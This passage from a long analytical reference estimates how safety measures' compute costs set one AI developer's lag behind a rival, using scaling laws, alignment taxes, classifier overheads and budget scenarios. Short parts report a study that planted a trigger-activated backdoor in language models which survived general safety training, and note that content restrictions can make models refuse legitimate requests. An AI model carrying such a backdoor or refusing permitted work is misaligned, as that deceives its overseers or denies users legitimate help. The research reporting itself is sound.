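*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an estimate between the two. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in one family share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against training compute is a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a γ of 0.454. At that value, a 20 percent penalty shortens the horizon by 9.6 percent (author's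 arithmetic).

A 30-day lag and the older doubling time of 207 days also give 9.6 percent, so the estimate fits the 2019–2025 trend well. It doesn't fit a 30-day lag combined with a four-month doubling time. If γ is still 0.454, a horizon that doubles every four months needs effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. About 20-fold of that must come from algorithms and data, which is within MIRI's range of 16- to 60-fold but far above the threefold figure behind the 30-day lag. The lag would then be 18 days and the shortfall 9.6 percent again (author's arithmetic). The other possibility is that newer training methods have raised γ. A range of 10 to 16 percent is therefore reasonable, but the 16 percent holds only if horizons have become more sensitive to compute than they were in these two families.

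Whitfill and colleagues also proposed a theory in which horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithm quality. Algorithms improve with experimental compute, though new ideas get harder to find. Because horizon and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the theory implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they projected a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For the two developers here, halving the growth rate of horizon would double the time lag but leave the ratio of their horizons unchanged.

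In theory, the shortfall could exceed 10 percent if each developer used only its own algorithms, rather than both having the same ones as in the baseline case. The safety-spending developer would then also run fewer experiments and end up with worse algorithms. With the values in the paper's appendix, where researchers' labour counts for two thirds of the research effort and compute for one third, the shortfall rises to about 12 percent. If research depended on compute alone, the shortfall would be about 18 percent (author's arithmetic). In both cases, the ratio eventually settles at a constant value.

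The evidence is thin, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They had 30 data points and inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. The line also levels off at the largest sizes. This is partly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, and correcting for that straightened the line. But a curve with a declining γ still fitted slightly better. On that curve, the percentage shortfall shrinks as compute grows, and because the curve has a ceiling, even the gap in hours would eventually close. The theory also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so it excludes a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

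### When errors are not independent

Sinha and colleagues assumed that steps are independent and that mistakes are never corrected, which gave them a simple formula, but the first assumption failed in their later experiments. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

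Earlier mistakes, as well as length, contributed to the decline. When the researchers edited the history to contain more wrong answers, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no more resistant. A slightly higher error rate would then lead to further errors, and a small compute penalty could have a larger effect than the formula predicts. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this pattern. Some of them also managed far longer sums in a single turn, with GPT-5 reaching 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, both at 80 percent accuracy. Since the leading models now reason in this way, self-reinforcing errors are probably a minor part of the gap between two such developers, at least on tasks this simple.

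METR's results point to a different departure from independence. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of METR's measurements, covers GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed only 1.6 percent of the time (author's arithmetic). Many failures evidently come from a skill the model lacks rather than a chance slip.

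The success curves also suggest that some failures occur because the model can't do the task at all, not because of random slips. If steps were independent and had the same error rate, the 80 percent horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon (author's arithmetic), but Kwa and colleagues found it 4 to 6 times shorter. Running the model again wouldn't help with tasks it can't do. The weaker developer could fix random slips by retrying and checking the result, and a second attempt would then lift a 46 percent success rate to 71 percent (author's arithmetic).

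Models also correct themselves. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, against 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Only uncorrected errors ruin a task, so the horizon grows faster if the model both makes fewer mistakes and catches more of them. If the error rate and the share of errors that go uncorrected both fall as C^(−0.155), the horizon grows as C^0.31, twice the exponent that the simple formula gives (author's arithmetic). Better correction may be part of the reason that the measured γ is so much larger than α. If correction became good enough for a model to finish tasks of any length, its horizon would be infinite, and the ratio between the two developers' horizons would not be meaningful during the lag before the second developer reached the same point.

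None of this overturns the fixed ratio, which requires only that the horizon be a power of compute. Independent steps are one mechanism that would produce a power law, but the straight line in the Llama and Qwen data is better evidence for the power law.

### Which compute the penalty falls on

So far C has stood for a single quantity, but developers divide compute among pre-training (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning, and inference (running the finished model). A 20 percent cut to each would reduce capability by a different amount.

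In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord compared inference compute with reinforcement-learning compute, using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, giving o1 100 times more inference compute raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The second line is half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. In a later chart, scores rose from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate. The difference between o1 and o3 fits too, since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

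For pre-training, Ord relies on older estimates that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Together these exchange rates give a rough price for a 20 percent cut in each kind of compute:

| Compute cut by 20 percent | Points lost in the middle of the AIME range | Extra inference per question that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 12% |
| Inference | 2.9 | 25% |
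| Pre-training | 4.4 | 40% |

(Author's arithmetic from Ord's exchange rates.)

A developer that can choose where to save should therefore take its safety compute from reinforcement learning, up to the limit of that budget. Suppose its training compute is split equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, as xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4. Taking the full 20 percent of training compute from reinforcement learning would cut that half by 40 percent, which 29 percent more inference would offset. Taking it all from pre-training would require 115 percent more inference (author's arithmetic). The developer loses this choice if safety rules determine which compute it gives up, for instance by requiring a check on every answer.

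These are educated guesses. The reinforcement-learning slope comes from one company and one kind of test, because other developers keep their training curves secret, and one of the two estimates for pre-training came from board games. Ord also argued that reinforcement learning had nearly stopped offering gains for little extra compute. While it was a small part of the training budget, multiplying it by ten added little to the total, but once it equals pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 from this source. A year later, the doubling time Faisal reports shows no slowdown in horizons. That doesn't refute Ord, who expected further gains to come from longer thinking, but it does make his slopes a poor basis for forecasting the horizon.

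If most gains now come from longer thinking, the penalty becomes an ongoing one. The developer that spends compute on safety can match its rival's thinking time per question, but then it has compute for only 80 percent as many questions.

### How well anyone can measure the horizon

A 16 percent difference in horizon is small compared with the error in measuring a horizon. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

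Comparing two models is easier than measuring one. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so much of the error cancels. But chance can still hide a small difference. The two developers' success rates differ by 3.7 percentage points at the rival's horizon, and detecting that with reasonable confidence would take about 1,500 independent attempts by each model at tasks of that length (author's arithmetic). METR makes around 1,000 attempts per model across tasks of every length. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but METR's published horizons could easily put the two developers in the wrong order.

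Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues list many differences from real work, including that a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. An error like this in the human times matters less for comparing the two developers than for estimating either one's horizon. If every human time were ten times too long, both horizons would shrink tenfold and the 16 percent difference between them would not change, though the gap in hours would be a tenth as large.

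An error that varies with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with its own estimates of human time, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks are too low. With a 30-day lag, the shortfall would be 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 14 percent on METR's tasks (author's arithmetic).

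Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the error is in the opposite direction for actual work. By his account, the horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks, at 80 percent success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart predicts. If horizons on real work doubled only once a year, a 30-day lag would shorten them by about 5 percent (author's arithmetic).

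METR has tried to answer both complaints. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new collection includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such a task can't yet reveal a gap between two developers, because both developers' models would score zero.

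## What safety measures cost in compute, and whether the share stays constant

The calculations so far use a 20 percent penalty as an example. Real safety measures range from some that save compute to others that use well over half of a developer's training compute, and researchers report the effect on compute in different units.

Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers intend. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike (2022), who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, described three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model is at some task than an unaligned one. A development tax is the compute, staff time and human feedback that alignment uses up. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

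Compute spent on development reduces usable compute directly, as τ does. Leike proposed expressing a performance tax in similar terms, as the extra inference compute needed to restore the model's old performance. If the model must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, though counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30 percent.

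Safety work that delays a release adds directly to the developer's time lag. Leike wrote that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and that by 2022 the same steps took about three. Three months is longer than the 51-day lag from a 20 percent compute penalty when compute grows fivefold a year, although a rival that wants a usable assistant also has to take most of these steps. Pausing training adds to the lag too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. If the pause lasted three weeks, it added as much lag as a 9 percent compute penalty would at the same growth rate (author's arithmetic).

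### Costs in training

Selective gradient masking is a way of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and it is unusually clear how much compute it takes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer reserves a few parameters for dangerous knowledge. Text labelled as dangerous changes only those parameters. Some of the harmless text trains the rest of the model with the reserved parameters switched off, and all remaining text trains the whole model as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the dangerous knowledge.

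Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. They then trained ordinary models of four sizes, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On general topics, it would need 5 percent less (the paper also gives the figure as 6 percent), or τ = 0.05.

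They also worked out the extra compute required by two simpler methods that delete text before training. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Penalty on general topics | Penalty on subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |

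The filters have negative penalties on general topics because total training compute stayed the same, so more of it went to history and culture. A developer that uses gradient masking therefore has a penalty of 14 percent, rather than 5, compared with a rival that uses the weak filter (author's arithmetic). In return, gradient masking removes biology more thoroughly, even where articles are mislabeled.

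A single τ also does not show how the loss of capability varies by subject. At fivefold growth in compute, the lag from gradient masking is 12 days on general topics and 108 days on medicine and chemistry (author's arithmetic). The lag on medicine and chemistry would matter to a developer selling to pharmaceutical companies.

The compute penalty depends heavily on the details of the method. An earlier version, which blocked more of the training signal, ended training with roughly the loss the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through, a penalty of about 80 percent relative to the filter. Shilov and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept, and its training run used nearly 200,000 times less compute than the 10^24 FLOP in the earlier examples (author's arithmetic).

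OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes models easier to understand by training them with most of their parameters forced to zero. The circuit for a simple task, meaning the part of the network that carries it out, was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with comparable loss. The compute penalty depends on how much more compute the sparse model needed to reach that loss. If a design needs M times the compute of an ordinary one, its penalty τ is 1 − 1/M. Needing twice the compute gives a penalty of 0.5, while needing ten times gives 0.9 and, at fivefold annual growth, a lag of 17 months (author's arithmetic).

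A developer might avoid most of that penalty. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. If this works for large models, a developer could sell the dense model and study it using the sparse one. The extra compute would then go to research, and the developer could choose how much to use.

Some safety training methods barely reduce a model's general capabilities. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic text to an ordinary training mix and found only a marginal effect on those capabilities. Safety training after the main run tends to reduce them more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which a reasoning model lost more general ability as it became safer. A developer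 that uses the same method to make a model safer can therefore expect a larger loss of capability, and a figure for that loss means little unless the level of safety achieved is also reported.

### Costs in inference

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that monitor conversations with its main model and block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They add to the cost of every answer but don't change the main model's training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimates the added cost at 23 percent of the price of the conversation itself, based on the number of tokens each classifier would process and Anthropic's public prices for models of that size. The classifiers also refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, which slightly reduces the system's performance.

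Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first used a larger classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which made the system more robust but increased its compute use by about 50 percent. They then added a smaller classifier that screened everything and passed about a tenth of conversations to the larger one. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this reduced the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4. Next they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The final system used a fortieth of the compute of the system with the larger classifier alone, and refused 0.05 percent of traffic.

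Applied to the original 23 percent, these ratios give the following overheads. They are approximate, because the two studies guarded different models.

| System | Overhead on inference | Share of serving compute |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23% | 19% |
| Larger classifier | about 35% | 26% |
| Two stages | about 6% | 6% |
| Two stages with probes | about 0.9% | 0.9% |

(Author's arithmetic, except the 23 percent.)

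In about a year, the compute penalty of monitoring for one kind of danger fell from close to the value in this reference's running example to below 1 percent. Monitors for other dangers would add to that penalty.

Converting a safety measure's inference overhead into a share of all compute requires knowing how much compute goes to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical company that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 4 percent to run safeguard classifiers. The classifiers therefore add 21 percent to the compute used to serve customers. At the overhead of Anthropic's latest system, they would use about 0.2 percent of the company's compute instead of 4 percent (author's arithmetic).

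The overhead could keep falling as models grow. A probe that reads every layer of a model of width d needs about one multiplication for every 12d multiplications the model performs, so doubling the width halves the probe's share of compute (author's arithmetic). The share used by a separate classifier also falls if a small classifier can keep monitoring larger models, but it stays constant if the classifier has to grow with the model it monitors.

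### When safety work improves the product

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using human feedback. Leike guesses that developing it cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Yet on prompts written by OpenAI's users, people significantly preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model uses about 1/135 as much compute per token (author's arithmetic). Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

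Human-feedback training can help or hurt a model's test scores, depending on the model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an earlier result in which this training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

In the lag formula, a penalty of −0.1 puts the safety-spending developer 22 days ahead at fivefold growth (author's arithmetic). It would not stay ahead for long, because a rival that saw the benefit would do the same work for commercial reasons. Training on human feedback, for example, is now standard practice. τ then includes only the work that a developer would skip if it cared just about its product.

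### Pledged and proposed shares

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would not have been spending a constant share of its compute, because the pledged amount was based on what it had secured by 2023. If total compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 level would be 1.25 percent of the total by 2027 (author's arithmetic).

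In a 2024 proposal that Gan also cites, Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, so the minimum amount would grow with the budget. A developer that spends a third this way has one third less for research and training than a rival with the same budget that spends nothing on safety, and lags it by 92 days at fivefold annual growth (author's arithmetic).

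The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes the most drastic shares. As an example, it suggests the US government require AI companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for building more capable models. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise if it seemed to work. Larsen and Dean's later proposal would instead cap the share for capabilities at 15 percent.

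These rules are meant to slow every company at once, so they need not open a gap between the companies they cover. If one company adopted the cap alone, cutting its capabilities share from the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example to 15 percent while its rival stayed at 64, it would fall about eleven months behind, assuming compute grows fivefold a year (author's arithmetic).

The AI Futures Project also explains why nobody can read τ off such a budget. Most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and companies know far more than a regulator about what their own experiments are for. Its solution is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from safety compute, so that anything useful for capabilities reaches their competitors too. In its own forecast, it assumes that the 25 percent for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly.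 The net penalty would then be 20 percent, or the full 25 relative to a rival that can use the published results equally well. (Whether the compute should come from customers or from capabilities research is Gan's main question, and a later section returns to it.)

### Does the share stay constant?

Leike argued that most of the cost of aligning a model does not depend on its size, because writing the code, hiring people to rate answers and running the experiments take about the same effort for a model ten times larger or smaller. As the budget C grows, a fixed cost F takes up a smaller share of it, F/C. If that share begins at 20 percent and compute grows fivefold a year, it falls to 4 percent after one year and below 1 percent after two (author's arithmetic). The lag falls from 51 days to 9 after one year and to less than 2 after two.

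But Leike expected spending to grow in practice, since a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. He also expected the methods to stop working once people can no longer judge the models' answers, and AI systems would then have to do much of the alignment work. If this work would take 1 percent of a new model's development cost without any tax, a 1,000 percent tax on the AI systems doing it raises that to 11 percent. If every generation needs the same proportion, the share is constant again.

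Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the case in which better performance makes safety dearer. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with α and β in this reference, their two equations are

p = k·P^b

s = h·S^a·p^(−θ)

P is the compute a developer spends on performance, and p is the resulting performance. S is the compute it spends on safety, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The elasticity b is the percentage gain in performance from 1 percent more P, and the elasticity a is the percentage gain in safety from 1 percent more S. The trade-off parameter θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent.

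Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (h/k^θ) · S^a · P^(−bθ)

To keep s fixed while P grows, S^a has to grow in proportion to P^(bθ). Therefore

S ∝ P^(bθ/a)

Safety compute grows faster than performance compute, and its share rises, if bθ/a > 1, or equivalently θ > a/b. The next table starts from a 20 percent share and sets both a and b to 0.5, the values Jensen and colleagues use in an example.

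| θ | Safety share at the start | After total compute grows 100-fold | After it grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 20% | 28% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 63% | 90% |

(Author's arithmetic.)

So the penalty is constant in this model only if θ equals a/b exactly, or if the developer fixes its budget and accepts whatever safety that buys. The same condition determines how the price of compute affects safety. Jensen explains in the summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that if safety needs a growing share of compute as capabilities rise, making compute more expensive is likely to make the race safer, because developers cut back on performance more than on safety.

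Little data supports the model. Jensen and colleagues assumed, based on a few safety benchmarks, that safety follows a power law in compute, and they did not estimate θ. Canale's preprint comes closer to a measurement. It examines the effort needed to bring models of different sizes to the same safety target, and fits that effort as a power of the number of parameters, N.

| Target | Growth of the effort | Effort for a model ten times larger |
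|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks (Pythia text classifiers) | N^0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Truthful answers (Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters) | N^(−0.05) | 0.9 times |
| No stated preference for risky behaviour (same models) | N^0.48 | 3.0 times |

(Exponents from Canale; last column author's arithmetic.)

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger takes 100 times the training compute, so safety's share of training compute would fall at least 25-fold in all three rows (author's arithmetic). The truthfulness result almost exactly matches Leike's prediction that the compute needed for safety would hardly depend on model size.

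Canale makes no claim about the largest models, and there are reasons not to extend these lines to them. For truthfulness and risky preferences, the exponents rose towards 1 at the top of the range. Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of power laws, a fit to small models underestimates the exponent for large ones, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. A part that makes up 1 percent of the effort but has an exponent 1 higher than the rest overtakes them once the model is about 100 times larger (author's arithmetic).

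A fixed target can also make the method look better than it is. If attackers' compute grows along with the developers', keeping a model equally safe on the same test won't be enough to keep it equally safe in the world. Extra compute may also not help at all with some problems. Canale planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, in models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, at most a few hundred training examples removed the backdoor, but it survived general safety training in four of the five models.

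### Performance taxes and the size of the model

A performance tax can also change with scale if the overlap between safety and capabilities inside the model changes. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal states. If the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, training can push the model towards safety without affecting any of them. If it partly overlaps with a capability, the push affects both. Young measures this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. At an overlap of 0.1, a developer could still get 95 percent of the largest possible safety gain with no loss of capability (√0.9 ≈ 0.95, author's arithmetic).

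The overlap has two parts. One comes from the subject matter and remains however large the model is. For instance, a model that has to refuse questions about making pathogens will probably always have some trouble with legitimate questions about pathogens. The other comes from crowding. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts end up slightly aligned. With m unrelated capabilities and a model of width d, crowding adds about m/d to the overlap. This amount shrinks toward zero as models get wider if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width, and stays constant if the two grow in proportion.

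Widening a model reduces the crowding slowly relative to the compute required. If depth grows in proportion to width d, the number of parameters grows as d³ and, under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows as d⁶. Halving the crowding by doubling the width then takes 64 times the compute (author's arithmetic).

Young's result is a theorem about an idealised model, and the tax it describes is lost performance rather than lost compute. To find out where the tax comes from, a developer can measure it on each task in models of several widths. If the tax falls as width increases, it comes from crowding, and if it levels off, it comes from the task. In Young's model, the tax can be negative when the direction that improves a capability points partly towards safety. Existing methods already bring the tax close to zero on most tasks. One that Young cites, by Niu and colleagues, reduced performance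 by less than 1 percent on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67 percent on mathematics and coding.

### Safety methods that change the exponent

The penalties discussed so far reduce usable compute without changing the loss curve. A safety rule could also make the model learn less from each additional unit of compute. For example, it might forbid a network design that improves with scale, or require the model to reason in readable words when reasoning in internal vectors would work better. If such a rule lowers the scaling exponent from α to α′, the share of compute effectively lost to it grows with the size of the training run.

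Let K be the compute that an unrestricted rival would need to match a restricted developer that trains with C. Their reducible losses are equal when

A·K^(−α) = A′·C^(−α′)

so K grows as C^(α′/α), which is slower than C. If the penalty is τ₀ at some budget C₀, then at any other budget

1 − τ = (1 − τ₀) · (C/C₀)^(−(1 − α′/α))

When α′ = α, the last factor is 1 and the penalty is constant. In the table below, the penalty is 20 percent at 10^24 FLOP, and the rule lowers the exponent from 0.155 to 0.145.

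| Compute of each developer (FLOP) | Equivalent compute penalty | Excess reducible loss | Shortfall in task horizon | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 20% | 3.5% | 10% | 54 days |
| 10^26 | 41% | 8% | 21% | 126 days |
| 10^28 | 56% | 14% | 31% | 198 days |

(Author's arithmetic, with fivefold yearly growth and the horizon exponent of 0.454 from Whitfill and colleagues.)

The lag grows by 25 days every year, even though both developers always have the same total compute and neither loses revenue. The difference in loss changes little, rising from 0.0072 to 0.0084 nats and then falling to 0.0066, because both models are nearing the loss floor. A developer that tracked only loss would therefore not notice the growing lag.

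In the long run, a large but constant inefficiency is better than a small reduction in the scaling exponent. An algorithm that always needs ten times the compute puts its user permanently 17 months behind. With the lower exponent in the table, the lag starts at under two months but passes 17 months after about 18 years at the same pace (author's arithmetic). The tenfold inefficiency is worse over the next few years, so a developer would prefer it only with a long horizon or if the exponent fell by much more.

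Some advantages grow with scale, such as the transformer's lead over the older LSTM design. If a safety rule had confined one developer to LSTMs, it would have had the same effect as losing 84 percent of the developer's compute at 10^15 FLOP and 96 percent at 3 × 10^16 FLOP (author's arithmetic).

The rising safety share in Jensen and colleagues' model leads to the same result. With θ = 1.5, safety eventually takes nearly all the compute, and the compute left for performance grows only as C^(2/3), where C is total compute. Reducible loss then falls as C^(−0.103) instead of C^(−0.155) (author's arithmetic), even though the AI model's training has not changed.

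To tell a lower exponent from a constant penalty, a researcher would train pairs of models at several sizes, one with the safety method and one without. For each model trained with the method, the researcher would estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, and subtract that from the compute actually used to find the percentage lost. That percentage is the same at every size if the penalty is constant, and rises with compute if the exponent is lower.

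Shilov and colleagues did half of this experiment. They trained ordinary models at four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, covering about a 56-fold range of compute, but they report the Wikipedia penalty of gradient masking only for the largest. In separate tests on children's stories, with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew. This is an encouraging sign of how well the method works, but it doesn't measure the penalty.

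Running gradient masking at all four sizes would reveal a large change in the exponent. If the penalty were 5 percent for the smallest model and the exponent fell from 0.155 to 0.145, the penalty for the largest would be 27 percent. A fall to 0.153 would be much harder to detect, because the penalty would rise only from 5 to 10 percent across the four sizes, and a few noisy runs could produce that difference by chance. The penalty would still reach 27 percent at 10^26 FLOP (author's arithmetic).

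## Developers on smaller budgets: fixed-budget models and open-weight models

A safety rule that lowers the scaling exponent acts like a compute ratio that falls every year. The actual ratio falls if one developer's compute grows more slowly than its rival's, for instance because it earns less. The shortfall then compounds, so the ratio no longer stays at the baseline's 0.8. In the extreme case, one developer's budget does not grow at all.

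### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues start two developers with $1,000 of compute each, or about 10^20 FLOP. One goes on spending $1,000 per model, while its rival multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which adds a factor of 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which add 2.8. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows by G₁ = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the rival's by G₂ = 3.92 × 3.57 = 14. After t years, the difference between their losses is

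A·C0^(−α) · [G₁^(−αt) − G₂^(−αt)]

With α = 0.155, the rival's reducible loss falls by 34 percent a year and the fixed-budget developer's by 19 percent (author's arithmetic). The rival pulls ahead at first. But as its reducible loss shrinks, 34 percent of what is left soon amounts to fewer nats than 19 percent of the other developer's larger remainder. The difference peaks when both losses are falling by the same number of nats per year:

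ln G₁ · G₁^(−αt) = ln G₂ · G₂^(−αt)

Solving for t gives

t = ln(ln G₂ / ln G₁) / (α · ln(G₂/G₁)) = 0.659 / (0.155 × 1.273) ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Compute ratio | Fixed-budget developer's reducible loss | Rival's reducible loss | Difference (nats) | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 1/70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 1/580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.4 years |
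| 10 | 1/340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 4.8 years |

(Author's arithmetic.)

The time until the peak depends only on α and the growth rates, not on A or the starting budget. It is counted from the year when the fixed budget was last enough to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues put that year at 2017 for a budget of $1,000. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so a developer that kept to that budget should have been furthest behind in the early to mid 2020s. With Kaplan and colleagues' smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years.

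Once the rival is close to the loss floor, nearly all of the difference in loss is the fixed-budget developer's reducible loss. Shared progress halves that loss every 3.3 years, and extra spending by the rival can hardly change the difference. But the time lag grows by almost six months a year, because the fixed-budget developer needs a year to make the progress that its rival made in about half a year (author's arithmetic).

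The rival's spending can't grow like this for long, since after 20 years it would reach $114 trillion, roughly the world's annual output (author's arithmetic). Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping the growth after five years barely changed the loss gap. However, stopping would raise the lag from 2.4 years to 4.7 and keep it there, because the fixed-budget developer would still have 1/580 of its rival's compute and would need 4.7 years of 3.92-fold annual growth to catch up (author's arithmetic).

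A developer that spends on safety is unlikely to be in such a weak position. Suppose instead that it and its rival use the same algorithms and both start at 10^24 FLOP, but its compute grows fourfold a year and its rival's fivefold. The difference in loss would understate how far it falls behind. That difference peaks at 0.0066 nats after two and a half years, slightly less than the initial difference from a constant 20 percent compute penalty, and falls to 0.0014 after ten years. By then the developer has 11 percent of its rival's compute, trails by ten months and has a task horizon 64 percent shorter (author's arithmetic, with the horizon exponent of 0.454).

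### What the benchmark and price data show

To get from loss to test scores, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to results on MMLU, using losses they inferred from the Chinchilla law. The gap in scores starts small, becomes large and then closes. If a task needs two or five correct answers in a row, the rival's lead lasts longer. The peak gap is also lower for such tasks, but this is an artifact of the sample, in which no model scored above 80 percent. The fitted curve therefore stops at 80 percent, which limits the chance of five correct answers in a row to 33 percent. Models can score higher than that limit, since Mertens and colleagues list GPT-4.5 at 84.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

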